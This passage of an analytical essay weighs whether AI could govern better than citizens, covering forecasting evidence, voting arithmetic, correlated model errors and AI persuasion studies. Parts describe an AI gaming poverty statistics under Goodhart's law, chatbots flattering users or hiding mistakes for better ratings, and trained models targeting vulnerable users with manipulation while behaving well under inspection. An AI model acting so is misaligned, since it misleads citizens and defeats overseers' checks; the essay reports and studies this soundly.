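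People also respond to policies. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that patterns in past data can break down when a government tries to use them, because the patterns depend on what people expected the government to do. For example, past data might show that unemployment falls whenever prices rise faster than usual, so a government might raise inflation on purpose to create jobs. But once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. An AI that had learned the old pattern more precisely than any economist would still wrongly predict more jobs, and with greater confidence.

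The usual remedy is to model the reasons behind people's behaviour and use the model to predict how they will act under a new policy. An AI might be very good at this. However, rule by AI would be a new policy too, and there are no data on how a whole population behaves under it. People might obey an AI more readily than a minister, or put more effort into outwitting it.

A computer can simulate a country a million times, but the results depend on assumptions that may be wrong. Hogarth and colleagues recommend simulation for some problems. In experiments on probability questions that people usually get wrong, participants judged quite accurately after watching simulated outcomes one at a time. The experimenters already knew the correct probabilities and had built them into the program, whereas nobody knows the corresponding facts about a country. A million runs would remove nearly all the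 random error, but if the model's builders were wrong about how people react to a curfew, every run would contain the same mistake. Simulation is still a useful check before anyone tries a plan, because it can show that the plan fails even on its own assumptions.

### Early signs of late results

Another way to avoid a long wait is to measure a surrogate outcome, something that changes sooner and helps predict the later result. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure as an early sign of whether a drug will prevent strokes. Economists sometimes combine several surrogate outcomes into a surrogate index. They use older data to work out how early outcomes, such as test scores and first wages, predict a late one, such as lifetime earnings. Then they measure the early outcomes in a new trial and use them to predict the late one.

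The calculation is valid only if the policy affects the late outcome entirely through the early ones in the index, and if the early outcomes still predict the late one as they did in the older data. Moving to Opportunity shows how the calculation can fail. The younger children behaved better soon after moving, but most of the early gains faded over the next decade, including on standardised tests. Benefits then reappeared in adulthood as higher earnings. Chetty and colleagues note that studies of preschool programmes and class size have found the same pattern. An index based on test scores would have predicted almost no benefit for the younger children. An index based on behaviour would have wrongly predicted a benefit for the older children, whose crime and problem behaviour fell in the first three years but whose later outcomes were, if anything, slightly worse.

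A better index would have included college attendance, which rose by 2.5 percentage points from a base of 16.5 per cent. That rise was visible several years before the earnings gains. Surrogates can therefore shorten the wait, but the right ones are much easier to choose after seeing the final result, and a new kind of policy may have no older data to guide the choice.

Judging a government by an indicator can also make the indicator less reliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse once officials use them for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. Suppose pupils' reading scores predict their later earnings because both depend on how well pupils understand what they read. If the government promises to raise the scores, and schools respond by drilling pupils on past papers, scores may rise while understanding stays the same.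 The scores would then be a poor predictor of later earnings.

Goodhart's law is a particular problem for a very capable AI. The skill that would make it good at reducing poverty would also make it good at finding easy ways to improve the poverty figures without reducing poverty. It could do this without intending to deceive anyone, because a system that searches widely for ways to improve a figure will find some that have no other effect. Overseers could reduce the risk by judging the AI on indicators that they keep secret and change often. That might work during a trial, but not if the AI later ran the statistics office.

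Public opposition gives governments early feedback, though it is hard to reduce to a score. Pesch and Vermaas argue in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber’s Dilemmas* that better administrative methods can't resolve wicked problems, and they recommend treating public opposition as an opportunity to learn. People who live beside a new freeway may notice what is wrong with it long before researchers can measure the harm. An AI could listen to far more of them than a minister could. But complaints are better at revealing harm to the people who make them than at showing whether a policy was worth it overall.

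### From a company or a city to a country

Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to prove themselves in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, before people trust them with high-stakes decisions. This is sensible and would reveal many kinds of incompetence at lower risk. If an AI bankrupted most of the companies it ran, people could rule it out without observing 430 constitutional decisions. It is less certain how far success in running companies would carry over to governing a country.

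Kahneman and Klein describe "fractionated expertise", in which professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not at others that look closely related. Auditors may be good at checking accounts and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends. An AI's skills might be more general than a person's, but a record of running companies can't show that those skills extend to ending a civil war.

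Some policies also work differently on a larger scale. The estimated effect of the restricted vouchers on younger children's earnings was positive in all five cities, which is good evidence that similar families elsewhere would benefit too. But the experiment offered vouchers to only a few thousand families, and many never used them. If every poor family in a city moved to its low-poverty neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods would no longer have low poverty. Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment provides no evidence about effects on the neighbourhoods' existing residents.

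The damage is also limited when a company or city fails under an AI, because customers can leave, courts can intervene and the national government can take over. An AI may behave well partly because of these checks, so a trial that includes them can't show how it would behave without them. Published results may also make AI look better than it is, through what Hogarth and colleagues call survivorship bias, since failed companies disappear and owners have more reason to publicise successes.

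Trials could produce evidence about decisions that cities make. If a hundred cities let AIs decide planning applications or set bus timetables, with another hundred chosen at random to continue as before, researchers could compare thousands of similar cases within a few years. They would learn whether AIs should decide planning applications, but they would learn much less about whether an AI should decide when to go to war, because cities don't make that decision.

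## Could an AI find the right political answers more reliably than citizens?

Judging a whole government may take decades, but people can compare ways of answering single questions. Some political questions may have correct answers, such as whether a lower speed limit would save lives. An AI that answers them more accurately than the average voter might still be less accurate than a majority vote, because a majority can be far more accurate than its individual members.

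### How many weak judges make a strong one

The Marquis de Condorcet, who described the voting cycle, also published the jury theorem in 1785. It applies to a choice between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly, and the voters judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. Its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters n, each right with probability p, the chance of a correct majority is

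P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who choose correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The table applies the formula to voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time and compares them with an imaginary AI that is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Who decides | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
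| One voter | 55% |
| 25 independent blocs of voters | about 69% |
| 101 independent voters | about 84% |
| The AI | 95% |
| 1,001 independent voters | over 99.9% |

The AI is more reliable than a group of 101 voters, about as reliable as a group of 270, and less reliable than a group of 1,001. A country whose millions of voters really judged independently would have no reason to ask this AI a yes-or-no question.

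Real voters watch the same news and follow the same parties, so they tend to be right or wrong together. If 1,001 voters form 25 equal blocs, and everyone in a bloc votes alike, their majority is only as accurate as 25 people. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for the number of independent votes that a group of N is worth:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

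The correlation ρ is 0 when one voter's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 when they always coincide. A correlation of just 0.04 would be almost impossible to notice between two neighbours, but it makes 1,001 voters equivalent to about 24 independent ones, and no electorate, however large, would be equivalent to more than 25.

Adding voters also makes a correct majority less likely when the average voter is right less than half the time. If independent voters are each right 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 voters is correct about 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1 per cent. A million independent voters who are each right 49 per cent of the time are almost certain to reach the wrong majority decision. Bryan Caplan claims that voters have systematically mistaken views on economics. Shared mistakes of this kind decide the result of a large vote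 because they don't cancel out as random errors do.

Voters can also be more often right than wrong on most questions but more often wrong on a few. Suppose each voter is right 60 per cent of the time on nine questions out of ten, and 40 per cent of the time on the tenth. If a very large number of them vote independently, the majority gets nine out of ten right, and an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time does better. So we can't use the theorem to tell whether the electorate or the AI would be more accurate until someone measures how accurate and how independent voters are on the questions that matter, and measuring their accuracy requires knowing the right answers.

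### A panel of AIs

The arithmetic applies to machines as well. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a panel of rival companies' models as a guard against power grabs, with outside investigators to check for collusion. Suppose the panel has three models, and each wrongly approves one bad plan in 20. If they judge independently, all three will approve only one bad plan in 8,000. But requiring all three to agree also means rejecting more good plans. If each model wrongly rejects one good plan in 20, again independently, the panel will reject about 14 per cent of good plans.

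Language models do not make their mistakes independently, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which is more worrying for a panel of the best AIs.

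These shared errors can make a panel less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but that answer often did not win the vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models would not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been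 right almost every time they agreed.

Two models that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time would both be wrong once in 400 cases if their errors were independent, and about once in 47 at Kohli's correlation. However, the right answer in this test was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. When all nine AIs disagree with that majority, they may share a blind spot, or they may have read the sentences more carefully.

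Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared three models' forecasts with real outcomes on 568 questions and still found a correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of the 0.77 comes from defining error as the forecast minus the outcome. Under that definition, two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would be making the same forecasts about the same events. The models were also older, so the figure is weak evidence about today's best systems.

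Panels are more accurate when their members have different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers, all built on one AI model but given different inputs, that identified members of the public speaking at council meetings. Between 24 and 30 per cent of each classifier's errors were made by neither of the others, and the majority vote was right 87.7 per cent of the time, more often than any single classifier. But *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which studied votes from 28 models, shows that errors shared by a panel's members set a minimum failure rate that adding members can't reduce.

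The consensus rule is therefore better suited to stopping a company from seizing power, the danger for which Bentham's Bulldog proposed it, than to catching moral error. Three rival companies probably don't all want the same company to seize power, so a plan that favours one should meet an objection. But they may well have trained their models on the same mistaken assumption about justice.

### The forecasting record

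Forecasting is the best available test of political judgment, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. The human record is a modest standard for an AI to meet. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on 284 experts who made tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades. They did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past.

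Some people in Tetlock's later tournaments, now called superforecasters, made reliably better forecasts than others. Deep knowledge of a subject does not seem to give experts an advantage over superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate.

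AI systems have caught up quickly. Forecasts are usually judged by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 70 per cent chance to an event that happens scores 0.09, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. The best of Spiro's three older models scored 0.161, while the combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, scored 0.084. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own tournaments, the site's professional forecasters outscored the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though one of those leads could have been chance.

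By July 2026, however, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for up-to-date information and combines forecasts from several models. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches, though the forecaster thinks AI is now close to human performance.

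ForecastBench generates its "dataset questions" automatically from series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. Its "market questions" come from prediction platforms and are supposed to need more judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that some market questions are just as easy to settle from a database, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but it fairly objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, and that the institute extrapolates from those predictions to compare superforecasters with AIs in 2026.

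Entrants also see the market price when they answer a market question, and may score well by staying close to it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, clearly beat the price after correcting for the number tested. This weakens the evidence for human insight as well as AI insight.

A government mostly needs a different kind of forecast, such as how crime would change if it cut the police budget rather than leaving it alone. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls these conditional questions and reports that AIs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there believed AIs were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. Cities may cut police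 budgets when their economies fail, and the failing economy may also cause crime to rise. An AI could predict the rise correctly without knowing whether the cuts caused it.

AI has matched the best human forecasters at predicting many short-term events. This supports premise 3, that AI governs better or one day will, more than AI's chess victories did. But no published record shows an AI choosing the better of two policies 95 per cent of the time, and the human experts it has matched were never close to that rate either.

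### Who marks a moral judgment?

Researchers cannot check an AI's moral judgments against later events, so they must choose another standard, such as public opinion. Dillion and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), had Americans rate advice on everyday dilemmas from the AI model GPT-4o and from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' letters in the *New York Times*. Participants rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

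This is impressive, since Appiah is an expert and writes well, but it measures what readers approve of. In 1800 many readers would have preferred an adviser who defended slavery to one who condemned it, and an AI that scored well with them would have repeated their error.

Another standard is consistency, which can be tested without knowing the right answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder reworded moral dilemmas without changing what was at stake. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question asked whether to refrain from an action instead of whether to take it. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. An adviser whose verdict changes with the wording must be wrong at least once. This test can therefore rule an AI out, but it can't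 show that an AI is reliable, because a consistent adviser can still be wrong every time.

Chiu and colleagues, in *MoReBench* (2025), graded models' reasoning instead of their conclusions. Philosophers wrote checklists for 1,000 scenarios, listing considerations that a good answer should mention and mistakes it should avoid. Models' scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict how well they did, which counts against assuming that an AI that excels at proofs will reason equally well about justice. A checklist is a sensible way to catch an AI that ignores someone's interests, but an answer gets no credit for a consideration that the philosophers missed. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to rule partly because it might find such considerations.

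### What an informed public would want

An AI may not need better moral judgment than citizens if it can work out what they would choose with better information. Political scientists call this choice the public's enlightened preference. They estimate it from a survey that records people's opinions, their answers to factual questions about politics, and traits such as income, age and race. They use a statistical model to estimate how opinion varies with knowledge among people who are otherwise alike. Then they predict what each person would want if she knew as much as the best-informed people like her, and add up the results.

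The philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016), has proposed using the method to govern. He calls it government by simulated oracle. Everyone would vote and take a short test of political knowledge, and the law would follow what the model says an informed public would choose. Suppose a country is voting on whether to build more homes:

| Group | Share of citizens | Share who pass the test | Support among those who fail | Support among those who pass |
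|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 60% | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Owners | 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

In an ordinary vote, 45 per cent support the homes and the plan fails. If only those who pass the test can vote, support rises to 47 per cent and the plan still fails, because most of those voters are owners. The simulated oracle gives renters their full 60 per cent weight but uses the opinions of informed renters, and the plan passes with 58 per cent. This is why Brennan can claim to answer the complaint that epistocracy would give more power to already advantaged groups.

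In the example, however, 6 per cent of citizens have determined what all renters supposedly want. If renters who pass the test also have safer jobs, the model may attribute an effect of job security to knowledge. A model can correct for job security if someone has recorded it, but not for differences that nobody measured. Someone must also choose which facts go on the test, and a test about housing supply might shift the estimated opinion in one direction while a test about flood risk shifts it in the other.

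An AI could improve on a survey by interviewing every citizen at length, but it would still be estimating what a better-informed public would choose, and that public doesn't exist. Researchers could partly test the estimate by giving a random sample of citizens several weeks of balanced briefing and debate, then checking whether their views move as the AI predicted. If they did, that would be good evidence that the AI can predict how information changes opinions, though it wouldn't show that the new opinions are correct.

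### Recognising the better judge

An old problem about experts applies to all of these tests. To know that someone judges better than we do, we apparently need to know the right answers already, in which case we wouldn't need the expert.

Suppose citizens are right on 80 per cent of some set of yes-or-no moral questions, an AI is right on 95 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the citizens mark the AI by their own answers, they will agree with it 77 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05) and conclude that it is wrong on nearly a quarter of the questions. They will give a perfect score to an AI that answers every question as they do, even though it is right on only 80 per cent.

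Kim and colleagues observed the same pattern when they used one language model to mark others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked them down wherever they were right and it was wrong. The researchers could detect these errors only because they had the answer key.

People often recognise from results that someone's judgment is better than their own, even when they couldn't have found the right answers themselves. A weak chess player can tell that a grandmaster is better by watching who wins, and a patient can see how many of a surgeon's patients recover. Without such results, people rely on credentials, other experts' opinions, or whether an argument persuades them, and a system that argues brilliantly could be persuasive on either side.

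The main ways of giving AI moral views are to collect many people's judgments, train the model on human ratings, or write it a set of principles. In a 2025 paper, *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that none of these gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to believe the AI's controversial verdicts. If a million people rate an answer highly, someone who thinks they are mistaken learns only that many people hold that view.

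A defender of AI rule could try to test an AI's moral judgment on questions where the accepted answer has changed. Developers could train a model only on texts written before 1700 and see whether it concludes that slavery is wrong. If it did, and also rejected other beliefs that people have since abandoned, that would be better evidence of moral insight than any rating by today's public. But the model might have taken its conclusion from a few early critics of slavery. The test would also show only that the model can get from past moral views to ours, while the AI that Bentham's Bulldog describes would have to go beyond ours.

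An AI may still be a better moral judge than people, and people may be able to get good evidence that it is. People may reasonably trust an adviser who is right whenever they can check and who has repeatedly changed their minds for reasons they still accept years later. Such trust builds slowly, and it can justify taking an AI's advice seriously well before it justifies giving the AI the final say.

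### What people know about their own lives

Citizens may also have information that no outside judge can obtain without them. People are often too optimistic about their prospects and care too little about the distant future, which casts doubt on a traditional argument for democracy, that each person is the best judge of her own interests. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* defends a weaker claim, the "necessary interlocutor principle", which holds that others may understand a person's interests better than she does but must discuss them with her to get them right.

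People know things about their circumstances that officials miss, such as which clerk demands a bribe before paying a benefit. They also know their own fears and attitudes, which can determine whether a policy works. The paper gives the example of a patient who is afraid of intravenous treatment and so avoids care. A doctor who didn't ask him and chose the treatment with the best average results would choose badly.

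Some of this information doesn't exist until people make up their minds. The philosopher Joseph Raz points out that reason can leave an individual's choice open until the person's inclinations settle it. The same can be true when residents choose between quiet streets and fast ones. An AI can't find such an answer in advance by studying the residents more closely.

This is a strong reason for an AI government to consult people, which it could do far more thoroughly than any ministry, but a weaker reason to give them votes. The paper's argument for the vote is that a society which disenfranchises people as incompetent will stop taking what they say seriously. That argument applies better to restricted suffrage than to AI rule, under which no citizen would have the final say and no group of citizens would officially count as less competent than another. Still, residents might give fuller and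 more honest answers if they could remove a government that ignored them.

### Citizens with AI advisers

An AI should be compared with voters who use AI, as well as with unaided voters. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* gives an optimistic account of how AI could explain policies to voters, monitor their representatives, attend council meetings on their behalf and suggest how to vote. The essay cites research on American newspapers which found that where coverage was heavier, legislators worked harder and voters knew more about their candidates.

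Current AI models can give unreliable advice on how to vote. In Japan, they recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could access the party's website but little from established newspapers. An AI that advised on shareholder votes mostly matched professional advisers, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its recommendation. Companies also own the assistants, so a citizen who wants to file a complaint against an AI company may have to rely on that company's product to do it.

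Bentham's Bulldog, who wants this arrangement only as a stage before handoff, notes that for a time in chess, a person working with an engine could beat a stronger engine alone. He doubts that such teams would remain the best option in politics. He thinks past societies with excellent AI advisers would still have kept some of their worst practices, because people ignore the moral advice they least want to hear. This is a real weakness of advice, but ignoring the AI does harm only when the AI is right, and citizens can't easily tell whether advice they dislike is mistaken.

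Another problem with advice is that it can make each voter more accurate but the majority less accurate. If the 1,001 independent voters all copy the AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, each voter's accuracy rises from 55 to 95 per cent. By the jury theorem, their majority was right over 99.9 per cent of the time before, and it falls to 95 per cent because they now share a single judgment. If the same people had previously voted as 25 blocs, copying the AI would raise the majority's accuracy from about 69 to 95 per cent. Whether advice helps the electorate as a whole therefore depends on how independent voters were before they took it.

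A few copiers are enough to have this effect. If 1,001 voters each have a 55 per cent chance of being right, the correct side wins by about 100 votes on average. If 200 of them copy the AI and it is wrong, the other 801 will almost never outvote them. The majority is then right almost exactly as often as the AI is, even though four in five voters never consulted it. Using AI advisers from several companies would help only a little if their errors were as similar as those of Kohli's nine judges.

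Spiro looked for such copying among Metaculus forecasters after the release of ChatGPT and found no clear sign of it, but his test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Ordinary voters might also copy more than these forecasters, who were skilled and had good reason to trust themselves. An adviser that gave the arguments on each side and withheld its verdict would preserve more of voters' independence, but those who would have done better by copying it would be somewhat less accurate.

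## What if the decision-maker can change what people want?

An AI that advises citizens can change what they want from a policy, as well as their beliefs about which policy will work. This makes its performance hard to compare with anyone else's. A self-driving car can't improve its safety record by persuading people. If it breaks a pedestrian's leg, the injury counts against it whatever she thinks of self-driving cars. But public satisfaction with a government can rise either because it gives people more of what they want or because their wants have changed to fit its policies.

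Suppose a city can afford either a tram line or a ring road. Residents value the tram at 8 and the road at 5. If the AI that governs the city campaigned for the road, residents would come to value the tram at 3 and the road at 9.

| What the AI does | Value by original preferences | Value by residents' preferences afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the tram, no campaign | 8 | 8 |
| Builds the road, no campaign | 5 | 5 |
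| Builds the tram after the campaign | 8 | 3 |
| Builds the road after the campaign | 5 | 9 |

The tram is best by the residents' original preferences, and the campaign makes no difference. The road with the campaign is best by the preferences they end up with. An AI judged by a survey after the opening would score higher by changing the residents' preferences than by building what they originally wanted. The survey would be accurate, because the residents really would be pleased. This differs from drilling pupils for a test, which raises the score without reaching the goal, because the campaign changes the goal itself.

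A ruler that can change people's preferences can change its own score when those preferences help determine which option is better, as they do with trams and roads. Some measures of government don't have this weakness. For example, whether a government has ended a famine doesn't depend on what it has taught people to think.

### A reward function that changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe such problems mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of a system that makes a series of decisions. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and a reward function scores the result. The system looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. Using one reward function for every step amounts to assuming that people's preferences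 stay the same.

Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They use a separate reward function R_θ for each "cognitive state" θ, which covers whatever affects a person's evaluations, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. An action a can now change both the world, s, and the person, θ:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) = the probability that action a leads from s and θ to s′ and θ′

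The same action may score well under R_θ and badly under R_θ′, and the model doesn't determine which reward function should count. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function a person could come to have. The choice between the tram and the road is an example.

In their simplest case, a system can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. In his ordinary state, Bob scores each step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and at −100 if it shows him one. The theories turn him into a believer, who scores being left alone at −100 and another theory at 100. The system has all this information in advance, so learning more about Bob wouldn't settle what it should do.

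### Which preferences should count?

The system could use people's initial preferences. It would then choose the tram, and it would protect Bob if he begins in his ordinary state. But if he is already a believer when the system meets him, it will keep showing him theories and win him back if he loses interest. A country that always judged its laws by the preferences of 1800 would have the same problem, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in.

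Using initial preferences can also lead a system to change people in ways they come to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write. He becomes a poet and hates it, but according to his original preferences, the AI should keep him writing poetry.

Judging a system by people's final preferences allows it almost any influence, provided that people are content at the end. Under this standard, the system would choose the road with the campaign, and converting Bob would be justified even if the system takes only one action. Carroll and colleagues compare this standard to a common way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them. A chatbot can earn a better rating by flattering people or hiding a mistake.

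A system that plans ahead can still gain by changing what people want, even if each moment is scored by the preferences people have at that moment. This method may seem fairer because an objection counts for as long as someone holds it, but later approval can outweigh the objection. Over three steps, Bob's scores for conspiracy theories are −100, 100 and 100, for a total of 100, whereas leaving him alone scores only 30. In the city, suppose the campaign takes one year and either project would be in use throughout. The tram scores 8 a year, while the road scores 5 in the first year and 9 in every later one. Their totals are equal after four years, and the road's total is higher from the fifth.

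Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of problems. If a permanent change in preferences would lead to higher average scores than any policy could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Planning over a shorter period isn't a complete remedy. A system that looks only a short way ahead will use misleading headlines that a longer-term planner might avoid, because they get clicks today and lose readers' trust later.

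Another standard is the preferences people would have had without the system's influence. This allows people's preferences to change, but it rules out helping them improve in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. It is also hard to apply to a government. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with a system that does nothing, but admit that "doing nothing" can be difficult to define. A state school has to teach something, and a city that builds neither project still affects which ways of travelling its residents get used to.

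Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious standard. The system may act only if people would value the result at least as highly as inaction under every set of preferences they could come to have. Suppose residents would value building nothing at 6 under either set of preferences. The road fails this standard because present residents value it at 5, and the tram fails because the campaign could lead residents to value it at 3. The city therefore builds nothing, although all its present residents want the tram.

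If building nothing is worth only 4, the road passes and the tram still fails. It fails because of preferences that nobody has and only the government could create. A standard meant to protect people from influence would then favour the road, the project that the influence was meant to promote.

A second example from Carroll and colleagues shows why a better formula is unlikely to solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more. The numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but disapprove of converting Bob, and no rule based only on the numbers can produce both judgments.

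An AI ruler would therefore need a view about which ways of changing people are legitimate, and people's later satisfaction couldn't show that its view was right.

### East and West Germans

Governments already change what people want, and the division of Germany is some of the best evidence. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, treated the division as a natural experiment. The regions that became East and West Germany had similar incomes before 1945, then spent more than four decades under communism and capitalism respectively. After reunification, East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

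An earlier version of the paper, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2005), reports that East Germans supported redistribution more than West Germans even after controlling for their economic incentives to do so. It estimates that the two groups' preferences would take one to two generations to converge. In *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) found that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed. Even young East Germans were more favourable to the state, which the researchers attribute to attitudes passed down in families.

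Migration may have skewed the comparison. Many people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who stayed may already have favoured an active state more than those who left. The larger difference among older people suggests that living under communism also shaped people's views, although older people differ from younger ones in other ways too.

NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* gives two possible explanations. Schools may have taught people the virtues of communism, or people may have got used to a large public sector. If habit was enough, an AI government could change what its citizens want without trying to persuade them. People in the East would also rate the same welfare programme higher than people in the West, partly because earlier governments had shaped what each group wanted.

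### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after discussing it with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

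Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by 8.3 points relative to a control group, and those told to use facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. A month after people talked to one model, GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The most persuasive set-ups also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Fabrication doesn't seem to explain the model's persuasiveness, because another model didn't become more persuasive when told to fabricate information.

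Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. Their 56 elite debaters included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than that. About 48 per cent of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

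Forty-three of the debaters then trained against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' own, at about the same speed. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in a short time.

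In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person relative to a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

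So one conversation with an AI usually leaves little lasting change. The participants were also volunteers in paid studies, talking by text to an AI they didn't know about a topic they hadn't chosen. A government has much longer to influence people. The East German state had more than 40 years, and an AI government could talk to its citizens every day. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effects or add to them. An AI could also survey people soon after talking to them, before the effect had faded.

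### Learning to please

The researchers in these experiments told the AIs to persuade. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) shows that an AI can learn to manipulate people without being told to. Williams and Carroll trained language models by reinforcement learning, using simulated users' feedback as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive the users who gave better ratings in response.

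When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. The problem would therefore be easy to miss. An inspector who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

The experiment shows that rewarding approval can be enough to produce manipulation, although it can't show how often AIs would manipulate real people, because its users were simulated. Developers could refuse to train an AI government on its approval ratings, which would remove the most direct incentive to manipulate people. But if citizens regularly chose among several AI systems and kept the most popular, they might still select the systems best at making themselves popular.

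### Schools, parties and laws

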